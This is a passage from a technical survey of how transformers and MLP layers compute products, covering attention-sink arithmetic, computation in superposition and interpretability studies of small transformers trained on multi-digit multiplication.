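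Some models have a sink built into the softmax. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), the baseline model's value at the first position was on average 0.42 times as large as later values. With a learned sink score that had no value attached, this ratio rose to 0.99, and attention to the first position fell from 6.0% to 0.5%. The simpler Softmax-1 method adds 1 to the softmax's denominator. If there is a single source token, its weight is exactly eˣ/(eˣ + 1), as in the smallest head, but without a sink token.

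With many ordinary tokens and one sink whose value is zero, the output is the weighted average of the ordinary values, multiplied by the share of attention that does not go to the sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that this share is a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is the logarithm of the sum of the ordinary tokens' exponentiated scores, minus the sink's score.

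The multiplication therefore depends on the length of the text. If n ordinary tokens all have the score x and the sink has the score 0, then u = x + ln n. With 100 ordinary tokens, the share is already 0.99 at x = 0, and a small change in x changes it about 25 times less than in the two-token case. The head could correct for this by raising the sink's score by ln n, but the correction would have to change as the text grows.

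The estimate of xy is also less accurate in a long text if only one token carries y and 100 others have value zero and score 0. That token's attention weight is then in the nearly exponential tail of the sigmoid. After subtracting the output at x = 0 and rescaling, the estimate at x = 0.5 is 29% too high, compared with 2% too low in the two-token case. A pair of heads with scores x and −x reduces the error to 4%, because the largest errors cancel.

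### Exact products without the softmax

Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights. If s₁ is the score of the first token, the output is

s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

With one source token that has score x and value y, this is exactly xy. No sink is needed, and neither factor has to be small. If the score is the product of a query feature u and a key feature v, the output is uvy.

With more than one source token, the head adds up the products. If x is in the query, the output is x times the sum of the y values at all the visible tokens. If each token holds its own x and y, and the query is constant, the output is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …, which is a dot product across the text. These sums are central to fitting a regression to a series of examples. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) explicitly constructs a transformer for such a task using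 linear attention layers.

A softmax head can imitate linear attention if its scores are small. Multiply all the scores by a small number t. Each of the n weights is then approximately

(1/n) · (1 + t(s − s̄)),

where s is the token's original score and s̄ is the average score. Subtracting the output of a head that attends equally to all tokens, and multiplying by n/t, leaves the sum of (s − s̄) times each value. The result differs from linear attention because the head responds only to how far a score is from the average. In the smallest head, the scores x and 0 average to x/2, so this procedure gives xy/2. Another factor of 2 is necessary to get xy, which is why the formula for that head multiplies by 4.

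### Why a softmax layer cannot square exactly

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu et al., 2025) proves that one causal softmax attention layer with a single head and no MLP cannot exactly square every entry of its input. "Causal" means that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Such a layer cannot exactly multiply pairs of entries either, because squaring an entry means multiplying it by itself.

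The proof uses inputs whose entries are all zero except one, which equals α. A correct layer would output α² for that entry and zero everywhere else. Before the nonzero token, the head has only zeros to attend to, so any constants it adds to the values there must be zero. After the nonzero token, the query is zero, which makes all the scores equal, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the visible tokens. This adds part of the nonzero token's value to outputs that should be zero. Setting the values to zero would prevent this, but the head then couldn't output α² at the nonzero token.

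Softmax attention would fail even without this leak. A head's output is a weighted average of values that are linear in the input, so for large α it grows at most linearly, whereas α² grows quadratically. Adding more heads to the layer does not change this. The output also cannot equal α² exactly over a limited range of α. It is an analytic function of α, so if it equalled α² on any interval, it would have to do so for every α.

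The smallest head shows that a softmax layer can still approximate a product. Liu and colleagues explain that their theorem does not contradict universal approximation results, which prove that suitable networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Those results allow some error, and the networks may need very many parameters.

The construction in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) covers the input space with a grid, stores the target function's value at every grid point, and uses attention to select the value for the point that best matches the input. An even grid would need about 200 points along each axis, or 40,000 in total, to give xy to within 0.01 for x and y between −1 and 1. A single ReLU layer can reach the same accuracy with 18 neurons.

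Attention can also compute products much more compactly than a lookup table. In a construction from *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), the scores are linear functions of the input, and large negative scores effectively remove all but two tokens from each softmax. The remaining weights are sigmoids of linear functions of the input, and the values multiply each weight by a coefficient. Adding several such terms gives the same output as an MLP layer with sigmoid neurons. Four terms are enough to approximate a product if constants in the scores shift the sigmoids to a point where they are curved.

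### MLP neurons as attention heads

The smallest head can also replace an MLP neuron. Many models use the activation function SiLU, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or a close relative. The smallest head outputs SiLU(z) when x and y both equal z. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) uses this fact to replace whole MLP layers.

In their construction, each token attends only to itself and to an extra "bias token" with value zero. If z is the neuron's input, the token's score is 0 for itself and −z for the bias token, so it gives itself a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its value is z, and the output is therefore SiLU(z). (The paper's informal explanation lists the two weights in the wrong order, but its formal proof has them right.)

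The head's output map then writes the result in the same direction as the neuron's output weights. One head with an internal dimension of 1 replaces one neuron exactly. Rescaled versions of SiLU approximate GELU to within about 0.02, and ReLU as closely as desired.

Any MLP construction for products therefore has a counterpart made of attention heads. But copying neurons one by one turns the four-neuron product into four heads, when two are enough. Huben and Morris give each head's query and value the same input z because a neuron receives only one number, but a head's query and value can have different inputs. If the query contains x and the value contains y, the head outputs y/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the same as a gated linear unit with a sigmoid gate.

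Each layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 96 attention heads with an internal dimension of 128. Huben and Morris calculate that fully converting its MLP layers to attention would add 49,152 heads per layer, each with an internal dimension of 1. They expect this to slow the model down because it replaces large matrix multiplications with many small ones and computes many scores that it then discards.

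The attention pattern is also unusual, since an ordinary causal head can attend to every earlier token. Huben and Morris show that a model can enforce the restriction through its weights, but this requires an extra residual stream dimension for every position in the text and a very large number added to the permitted scores. They state that about 1.6 billion is enough for GPT-2, but their own limit on the size of the query-key weights implies about 13 billion. They warn that such large terms would interact badly with common training methods. The conversion is therefore useful mainly for showing how neurons and heads are related, and is unlikely to describe how a trained model multiplies.

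### Multiplying by a frequency

Sälzer and colleagues multiply a number y by a token's frequency using a ReLU gate and an averaging head. The construction is exact despite the softmax, because equal scores give exactly equal weights. They mention the product of the counts of "nvidia", "intel" and "deal", which measures how much the three words occur together. The method works with frequencies and never computes the counts themselves. To compare polynomials in the counts, it gives every term the same denominator.

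For example, suppose a model has to decide whether the number of a's times the number of b's exceeds the number of c's. The text has 99 tokens and an end marker, for a total of 100 positions. With 4 a's, 5 b's and 18 c's, the model multiplies the frequencies of a and b to get 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002. It then multiplies the frequency of c by the frequency of the end marker to get 0.18 × 0.01 = 0.0018. The first product is larger, so the answer is yes, which matches the counts, since 4 × 5 = 20 is larger than 18.

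Computing a polynomial of degree d takes at most d attention layers. The width of the residual stream grows in proportion to d times the number of terms, because the model stores each partial product separately. Precision also matters, because a difference of 1 between two products of counts shrinks to 1/n^d in a text of n positions. At degree 3 and 1,000 positions, this is one part in a billion. Sälzer and colleagues note that the number of bits only has to grow with the logarithm of the length, but formats with few significant bits could not distinguish nearly equal products.

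The method also requires every position to hold the same y, so every token must be able to attend to the whole text. In a causal language model, each position has only the frequencies up to that point. In the text "aabb", for example, the frequencies of a up to each position are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2. When the model uses this method to square the frequency of a, the gate keeps the first two values, and the average over the four positions is 0.5 instead of the correct 0.25. For "bbaa", the same procedure gives about 0.21. A transformer without a causal mask can therefore compute the product exactly, but the construction does not carry over directly to models that generate text from left to right.

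## Computing many conjunctions with few neurons

A single ReLU neuron can compute the conjunction of two on/off features. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons. If only a few features are on at a time, many pairs can share a neuron. A layer can then compute all the conjunctions with far fewer neurons, though each result has a small error.

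In the Universal AND problem, the input consists of m on/off features, at most s of which are on, and one MLP layer with d neurons must make every pairwise AND linearly readable. This means that for each pair, some fixed weights must combine the neurons' outputs into a number within ε of the correct 0 or 1. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni posed the problem in 2024, then developed it under that name with Lawrence Chan in a follow-up paper, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024).

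Without any neurons, (x + y)/2 − 1/4 approximates AND(x, y) to within 1/4 on all four on/off inputs. No additive function does better, because its mixed difference is 0 and that of AND is 1, so at least one of the four errors must be 1/4 or more. But such readouts are of little use in combination, because adding the ones for AND(x, y) and AND(z, w) gives (x + y + z + w)/2 − 1/2, which is also the sum for AND(x, z) and AND(y, w). Neurons are therefore useful only if they bring the error well below 1/4.

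### Sharing neurons between pairs

In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU. It outputs 0 if at most one feature in its subset is on, 1 if two are on and 2 if three are on. The readout for AND(i, j) is the average output of the neurons whose subsets contain both i and j.

A small example, with regular instead of random subsets, has eight features at the corners of a cube and 14 neurons with four features each: one neuron for each of the six faces, one for each of the six rectangles that join opposite edges, and one for each of the two sets of four corners in which no two are neighbors. Each of the 28 pairs of features then shares exactly three neurons, and any three features share exactly one.

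| Features that are on | Outputs of the three neurons for i and j | Readout | Correct AND(i, j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| i and j | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| i, j and k | 2, 1, 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| i only | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| i and k | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| i, k and l | 2, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| k and l | 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 or 0 | 0 |

The errors come from other active features. When i and k are on, the neuron that contains i, j and k outputs 1, because k and j have the same effect on it. This neuron makes up a third of the average for AND(i, j), so the error is 1/3. With three active features, a threshold between 2/3 and 1 still separates true conjunctions from false ones, but the errors are larger than the 1/4 of the additive readout. The method improves on the additive readout only in larger layers, where a third feature appears in a smaller proportion of a pair's neurons.

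Suppose each of d neurons includes each feature with probability p. About p²d neurons then include both features in a given pair, and a fraction p of those also include any given third feature. With 1,000 features, 5,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each pair has about 50 neurons. If i is on and j is off, every other active feature adds about 0.1 to the readout for AND(i, j), with a standard deviation of about 0.04 across pairs. If i and j are both off, two other active features together add about 0.01 on average, because a neuron responds only if it includes both. This layer has about a hundredth as many neurons as a layer with one neuron for every pair.

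### How the number of neurons grows

A smaller p reduces the error, but p²d must be large enough to give every pair its own neurons. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log²m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴m neurons. The error is then at most on the order of s² log²m/√d if i or j is on. If both are off, it is on the order of s³ log⁴m/d. They conclude that about log⁸m/ε² neurons are enough for a fixed s, which grows more slowly than any power of m.

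This result is asymptotic, so it shows how the number of neurons needed grows with m, but not how many a particular model would need. At realistic sizes, the logarithmic factor dominates. With natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1, log⁸m/ε² is about 500 million for m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, or a thousand times the number of pairs. The 5,000-neuron example needs far fewer neurons mainly because it allows much larger errors on a small minority of combinations.

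These figures also assume that each feature has its own input dimension and can be read without error. In a transformer, an MLP layer may instead have to read features that the residual stream holds in superposition. If the stream has d dimensions and the feature directions are random, each active feature adds an error of about 1/√d to the readout of an inactive one. A neuron that sums pm features therefore has a total error of about √(pm/d), because independent errors partly cancel. With p around 1/√d, this error stays below 1 only while m is less than about d^(3/2), ignoring logarithms.

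Handling m features takes about m^(2/3) neurons, the number given in the abstract of the paper by Hänni and colleagues, so a layer of width 4,096 could handle about 262,000 features. Their Theorem 2 gives a smaller number of neurons, about √m/ε², but the noise estimate above does not support it for random subsets.

Errors also build up if one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correcting layer after each AND layer, which pushes values near 0 and 1 back towards 0 and 1. If at most s features are on at every stage, a network of width about m^(2/3)s² can then imitate a Boolean circuit of width m and any polynomial depth on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. The network uses two layers for each layer of the circuit.

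### Random weights and quadratic neurons

Hänni and colleagues prove that the subsets are unnecessary, because a ReLU layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases also makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. The number of neurons again grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. The readout for AND(i, j) adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights for i and j have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. If i and j are both on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. The inputs to the same-sign neurons therefore vary more, which raises their average output after the ReLU. If only one of the two features is on, both groups have the same average output and the readout is close to 0.

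This version also accepts inputs in superposition, and m can be any fixed power of d. The d^(3/2) limit therefore applies to the random-subset method, not to ReLU layers in general. This version requires all input vectors to have about the same length, because other active features change the size of the signal. Hänni and colleagues add two layers to equalise the lengths where necessary, though normalisation might do this in a transformer.

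Because random weights can make every conjunction readable, probes (linear classifiers trained on a model's activations) are harder to interpret. A probe may detect AND(i, j) in a layer even if the layer learned nothing about i and j together. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that a successful probe may be weak evidence that the model uses the concept.

Neurons that square their input do even better than ReLU neurons. The square of a sum of features contains only single features and pairs, whereas the output of a ReLU neuron also depends on triples and larger groups, which a readout for one pair can't fully remove. For an input with r dimensions, r(r + 1)/2 squaring neurons are enough to compute every quadratic function of it exactly, including the product of the readouts of features i and j. The only error in that product is therefore the interference already present in the two readouts.

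The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into r dimensions grows exponentially with r. A layer of d squaring neurons can therefore handle a number of features exponential in √d, compared with d^(3/2) for random subsets and ReLU. However, compressing the features to r dimensions increases interference. With 2,080 neurons, r is 64, and each active feature typically adds an error of 1/√64, or about 0.13, to the readout of an inactive feature.

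### Bounds for a chosen list of conjunctions

Making every AND readable is easier than writing a chosen list of them into the residual stream for later layers. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study a network that must compute m′ particular ANDs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. They prove that if each weight has a fixed number of bits, such a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, although it can store exponentially many.

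The proof counts how many different tasks the weights must be able to specify. The same m′ ANDs can appear at the outputs in m′! different orders, so the weights need about log₂(m′!) bits. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. Two n × n matrices with 8-bit weights hold 16n² bits, so n must be at least about 1,075. The bound doesn't depend on the activation function, and it still applies up to a constant factor if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half.

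Universal AND with clean inputs needs far fewer neurons than this, but it does not contradict the bound because its matrices are not square and its large readout matrix, rather than its neurons, holds the information about which AND belongs to which output. The requirement is also weaker if the order of the outputs does not matter. In that case, Adler and Shavit obtain a bound of about m′ bits when the list includes a constant fraction of all pairs, up to half of them.

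Adler and Shavit's own construction uses on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, which is close to the minimum, and a fixed number of layers. It computes the ANDs without error when at most two inputs are on. For most ANDs, it assigns a random set of neurons, called an output channel, to the output instead of the inputs. Both inputs feed this channel, and each neuron subtracts 1 as before. Further steps average over the channel and remove the noise from overlaps. Features that occur in many ANDs would cause too much overlap, so the construction gives them reusable codes similar to the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues.

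Allowing more active features requires many more neurons. With v active inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about v2^v log m, and v2^v is already 10,240 for v = 10. The construction also assumes sparsity, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

### Checking feature pairs in an attention head

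An attention head can also test for conjunctions, with one feature at the source token and the other at the receiving token. If a and b are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, the score is aᵀWb, where W combines the head's key and query maps. To raise the score by 1 when the source has feature i and the receiver has feature j, W needs a term φᵢφⱼᵀ. This term has rank 1, and the rank of W is at most the head dimension, so without superposition a head can check about as many unrelated pairs as its head dimension. It can check more if the pairs have a regular structure. For example, all pairings between two groups of features need only one rank-1 term.

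Superposition raises the number of unrelated pairs a head can handle to about the head dimension (d_head) times the residual stream dimension (d_resid). The method adds up the terms for all N pairs, compresses the result to the permitted rank with a random projection, and rescales it to restore the signal. With one active feature at each position, each irrelevant pair adds an error of about 1/√(d_head · d_resid) to the score. The errors of N pairs combine to about √(N/(d_head · d_resid)), which stays below 1 until N approaches d_head · d_resid. But no feature can be in more than about d_head of the pairs, because pairs with only one of their two features present cause larger errors.

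GPT-3 has a head dimension of 128 and a residual stream dimension of 12,288, whose product is about 1.6 million. If a head checked 1% as many pairs, or about 15,700, the typical error in a score would be 0.1. The softmax can tolerate errors of this size. If the head multiplies all its scores by a large constant, almost all the attention goes to the tokens with the highest scores, and small errors rarely change which tokens these are.

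Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, proves matching upper and lower bounds for a similar task, in which an attention layer must recognize a given set of relations between tokens. The heads' total key dimension must grow in proportion to the number of relations divided by the residual stream dimension, up to logarithmic factors. Splitting the same total dimension among several heads reduces interference and lets the layer recognize more relations. In Adler's experiments, performance changed sharply at the predicted capacity. The advantage of several heads persisted in a full transformer block trained with fixed GPT-2 embeddings.

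### What small trained networks learn

Networks can learn to share neurons between conjunctions, but they do not necessarily learn the random-subset method. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a ReLU layer with a linear readout to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 clean inputs. The standard setting had 1,000 neurons and exactly three active inputs per example. Because almost all the ANDs are 0 in any example, Newgas weighted the rarer cases more heavily in the loss.

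The trained layer was dense, with every neuron reading every input and contributing to every output. Within a neuron, the weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair x and y, this divides the neurons into four groups. Ignoring the other inputs and using a bias of 0.05, the groups have the following outputs:

| x, y | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 for x, −0.25 for y | −0.25 for x, 0.1 for y | Both weights −0.25 |
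|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives exactly AND(x, y). As with random Gaussian weights, the readout adds the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the others. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error in this circuit is proportional to s²/d. The corresponding formula for random subsets, with p as chosen by Hänni and colleagues, gives s/(√d log²m), which falls more slowly as the layer grows.

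The network did not switch to one neuron per AND even when it had enough neurons. It began to fail with 10 or more active inputs, especially if it had no more neurons than inputs. In some of these runs it learned a purely additive readout, about 0.4(x + y), and in others it hardly changed its initial weights and relied on the readout alone.

Output channels have also appeared in training. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found them in several small networks that they trained on Boolean functions and then fully reverse-engineered. This is compatible with Newgas's result because Newgas's network had to compute every pair, while a network that has to compute only some conjunctions can give each one its own set of neurons.

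Other experiments used an easier function than AND. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 separate inputs. The network appeared to do better than 50 neurons should allow, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the gain to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), however, reports that a version trained on the fourth power of the errors instead of the square gave each input a sparse code over the neurons, which is closer to the theoretical constructions.

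The choice of loss function matters because sharing neurons spreads small errors over many outputs. If one of 4,950 ANDs is true, a network that always outputs zero has a total squared error of 1. A network that is off by 0.02 on every output has a total squared error of 1.98, so squared loss favors the network that computes nothing. If errors are raised to the fourth power instead, the totals are 1 and 0.0008, and the second network has the lower loss. Whether a model learns to share neurons may therefore depend on how heavily the loss penalizes small errors, but toy experiments cannot show whether this is true of language models.

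The ReLU constructions for computing ANDs assume that features are either on or off, and they give different outputs when features take values in between. If x and y are both 0.5 and everything else is off, the random-subset layer gives 0, because each neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1). The layer with random Gaussian weights has no biases, so halving both inputs halves the readout from 1 to 0.5. Only the layer of squaring neurons gives the product, 0.25, apart from interference.

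## Small transformers trained to multiply

The constructions so far prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Several groups have tested this by training small transformers on tasks whose answers are products. The models learn to multiply real numbers only approximately. When whole numbers are written as digits, the models learn to multiply single digits quite easily, and most of the difficulty seems to be in adding the results.

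### Multiplying real numbers

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* compares multiplication with two other basic steps of numerical algorithms, copying entries from one position to another and applying a linear map to vectors. Each input is a sequence of vectors with random Gaussian entries. In the multiplication task, the model must multiply one block of a vector's entries by another block of the same vector, entry by entry. Both factors are at the same position, so the model doesn't have to fetch either from elsewhere in the sequence.

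Two-layer transformers reached a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸ on copying and on linear maps. On multiplication, even an eight-layer transformer reached only about 10⁻⁶. Widening the attention layers, adding heads and enlarging the MLP layers also helped little.

If the entries have a variance of 1, the products have a typical size of 1, and a mean squared error of 10⁻⁶ means a typical error of 0.001. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but float32 rounding would allow a mean squared error of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, 70 million times lower.

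The theorem about exact squaring cannot explain this gap, since it covers only a single attention layer without an MLP. A transformer with MLP layers can represent more accurate products than these models learned. If one MLP layer computes each product with four GELU neurons and inputs scaled by 0.01, the mean squared error on standard Gaussian inputs is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, ignoring normalisation, and float32 rounding adds almost nothing. That error is nearly twenty times smaller than the eight-layer model's. However, gradient descent is unlikely to reach the very large output weights this construction requires.

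The measured errors show how accurate a model can be with a given training method, but not how it multiplies. An eight-layer transformer could use the curvature of its neurons, the attention weights, or both, with the same error in each case. Only an analysis of its weights and activations could distinguish these mechanisms.

### What a model can express and what training finds

Liu and colleagues studied multiplication because gradient descent depends on it. In a least squares problem, the goal is to find the x that brings Ax closest to b, and the gradient is proportional to Aᵀ(Ax − b). When A, x and b are single numbers, this expression becomes a(ax − b) = a²x − ab. The first term is a product of three factors, so a model that multiplies inaccurately will also compute the gradient inaccurately.

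The gradient is a polynomial in the inputs, which suggests using an architecture that computes polynomials. Liu and colleagues tried linear attention and gated convolutions. A gated convolution forms a weighted sum over positions and multiplies it, entry by entry, by a linear projection of the current token. Both architectures can represent a step of gradient descent exactly, apart from rounding.

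Models with exact multiplication built into their architecture still did not learn a precise algorithm for least squares problems when trained end to end, that is, to output the solution directly. Their error stalled at about 10⁻⁵. With a new training recipe that reduces noise in the training gradients, the error fell to about 10⁻¹³, but on an easier task in which the model receives a current guess for x and only has to output the gradient at that point. The improvement is therefore not due to the recipe alone.

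Normalisation may also be an obstacle, because dividing by the size of a vector makes the network's output non-polynomial. Liu and colleagues measured its effect in gated convolutions, so their figures do not show how much of the transformers' error comes from it.

### How a model multiplies four-digit numbers

Multiplying whole numbers is a different problem. In long multiplication, you add the digit products for each column and any carry from the column before. For 47 × 86, the units column is 7 × 6 = 42, so the model should write 2 and carry 4. The tens column is 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 84, so it should write 4 and carry 8. The hundreds column is 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, so it should write 0 and carry 4. The answer is 4,042.

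Digit products are easy to compute because digits take only ten values. A ReLU layer can use the squaring identity with a piecewise-linear function that equals the square at every whole number. The sum of two digits lies between 0 and 18 and their difference between −9 and 9, so each square needs 17 kinks, and 34 neurons plus linear terms give the exact product of any two digits. Multiplying real numbers over the same range with a small error would take far more neurons.

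*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer that multiplies two four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. The model reads and writes each number starting with the units digit. It learned through implicit chain of thought, in which the training examples at first include the intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, these steps would be 48, 360 and their sum, 408. The training procedure then removes eight tokens of these steps at each pass through the data, until the model has to produce the answer without them.

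Call the digits of the two factors a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃, starting with the units. The hundreds digit of the answer depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, as well as the carry, which in turn depends on lower products. The model collects the digits for these products in two steps:

| Position | Pairs of digits that first-layer heads collect there |
|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁; a₀ and b₂ |
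| Units digit of the answer | a₁ and b₀; a₀ and b₁ |

Each first-layer head attends mainly to one pair of digits and stores the result at the current position. When the model is about to write the hundreds digit, second-layer heads attend to these earlier positions and retrieve the stored results. Bai and colleagues found similar attention patterns for the other digits. This tree-like arrangement lets two layers gather more pairs than a few heads could fetch directly.

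The written steps in the training examples multiply a whole four-digit number by a single digit, so the tree of digit pairs is not simply a compressed copy of those steps.

### Where the model multiplies the digits

Attending to two digits does not multiply them. If a first-layer head gives a share α of its attention to one digit and the rest to the other, its output is approximately

αA + (1 − α)B,

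where A and B are the vectors that the head produces for the two digits. Bai and colleagues call the set of these outputs a Minkowski sum, which contains every sum of a vector from one set and a vector from another. They describe the heads as implementing the partial products in this way. But the formula only adds the vectors, so as long as α does not depend on the digits, the mixed difference is zero.

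The head's output can still identify both digits, so a later nonlinear step can compute their product from it, but a linear readout cannot. The best additive estimate of ab for random digits is 4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25, which gives 60.75 for 9 × 9 and −20.25 for 0 × 0. Its root-mean-square error is 8.25.

The model must therefore form the digit products after the first layer's attention. Bai and colleagues trained linear probes to read the total of each column, including the carry, from the residual stream between the second layer's attention heads and its MLP. The probes were much more accurate on this model than on one that had failed to learn the task. This suggests that the model has already computed the products by that point, most likely in the first-layer MLP.

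The evidence for this is indirect, because Bai and colleagues never isolated that MLP. A probe can do well without any products, since an additive readout of the digits explains 83% of the variance in a sum of digit products. The failed model is a weak baseline, because it may not have brought the necessary digits together. A more direct test would measure the mixed difference between two digits in the stored vectors before and after the first MLP.

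Even an accurate probe does not prove that a model uses what the probe reads. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a transformer to find a given digit of a number N written in base B. The obvious formula divides N by a power of B, rounds down and takes the remainder after division by B. Probes could read the formula's intermediate values from the model, but the causal route that Darade and Thorat identified did not carry these values to the output. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) tracked Bai and colleagues' column totals in a much deeper model. Interventions gave nearly perfect control over one of these totals in the late layers, but much weaker control over the answer.

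Bai and colleagues also found that the successful model represents digits with waves of a few frequencies. One wave alternates between even and odd digits, and another repeats every five digits. Together, these waves place the ten digits at the corners of a prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, are at matching corners. A similar plot of the failed model's digit representations showed no obvious pattern.

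Six wave functions, including a constant, explained a median of 84% of the variance in the digit embeddings and 99% in the final hidden states. On average, six functions would explain about 56% of the variance in ten random numbers, so the fit is moderate for the embeddings and strong for the final states. Adding the remaining frequencies gave a perfect fit, but this isn't evidence because ten independent functions can fit any ten numbers. (The paper counts eight functions in this larger set.) The waves describe how the model represents digits, not how it multiplies them. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies multiplication modulo n, which has no columns or carries and is closer to modular addition.

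### Why the middle digits are hard to learn

When Bai and colleagues trained the same two-layer transformer on the questions and answers alone, it got only about 1% of the answers right, though it predicted about 81% of the individual digits correctly. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the hundreds digit, but never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 did not help, and neither did using a 12-layer model with eight heads per layer.

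Bai and colleagues argue that the failed model gets stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer lead towards a better solution. To test whether the model had learned to combine distant digits, they changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on the output. The successful model's middle output digits responded to all the input digits that determine their correct values, but the failed model's did not.

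A second training objective required a linear readout from two second-layer heads to predict the column totals. With this objective added, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. It learned a tree of digit pairs too, but one second-layer head also attended to all the relevant digits at once. Accuracy alone therefore does not reveal the circuit, since two models can multiply almost equally well with somewhat different attention patterns.

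Other experiments support the view that adding up the products is harder than computing them. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), small models that wrote out their steps learned the partial multiplications reliably, but failed when they had to sum as many as nine terms at once. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, varied the number of non-zero digits in a five-digit multiplier. A one-layer transformer got 85.3% of the answers right when only one digit could be non-zero. With two such digits, accuracy was 16.8% if they were at opposite ends and 5.2% if they were next to each other, which makes more of the products overlap. With three such digits, accuracy was 0.2%.

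*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers to multiply a 40-digit number by a single digit and found that they learned the answer from both ends towards the middle, whatever order they wrote the digits in. Each column in that task contains at most one digit product, so something besides the number of products, possibly the carries, must also affect the order of learning.

Whether ordinary training fails also depends on how the digits are formatted. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit multiplications without written steps, with the highest digit first. A model trained without spaces between the digits got 1% of the answers right. With a space token between the digits, three runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space gives the model a free position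 at which to work out the next digit, whereas without spaces the same position must also represent the previous digit. They did not test this against other explanations, such as the extra computation that additional tokens allow, and they trained the version without spaces only once.

| Experiment | Digits in each factor | Training or format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2 layers | 4 | Answers only, units first | about 1% |
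| Bai and colleagues, 12 layers | 4 | Answers only, units first | about 1% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2 layers | 4 | Implicit chain of thought | 100% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2 layers | 4 | Column totals as an extra objective | 99% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, 6 layers | 4 | Answers only, no spaces | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, 6 layers | 4 | Answers only, with spaces | 78–89% |
| Qiu and colleagues, 1 layer | 5 | Answers only, either order | 0% |
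| Qiu and colleagues, several layers | 5 | Answers only, highest digit first | 79.1% |
| Qiu and colleagues, several layers | 5 | Answers only, units first | 99.9% |

The last result is hard to reconcile with Bai and colleagues' 12-layer model, which also wrote the units first and failed on shorter numbers. Qiu and colleagues report training for 5,000 steps with 64 examples each, or 320,000 examples in total. Bai and colleagues used 80,800 different examples but repeated them many times, so their models saw more examples overall. The greater variety in Qiu and colleagues' data may have helped. But Qiu and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varied across random seeds, so their result needs to be replicated before concluding that depth and digit order are enough.

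### What head ablations and patching show

Qiu and colleagues also tried to identify which heads performed which parts of the calculation. They used a one-layer transformer with three heads, which multiplied a five-digit number by a single digit with 99.8% accuracy when it wrote the units digit first. They sorted the test problems by the step each one required: a simple digit product, a carry, or a carry that affects a further carry. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over the dataset and measured the model's loss.

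| Step required | Head 0 replaced | Head 1 replaced | Head 2 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit product | 0.32 | 0.63 | 5.55 |
| Carry | 7.85 | 0.98 | 1.26 |
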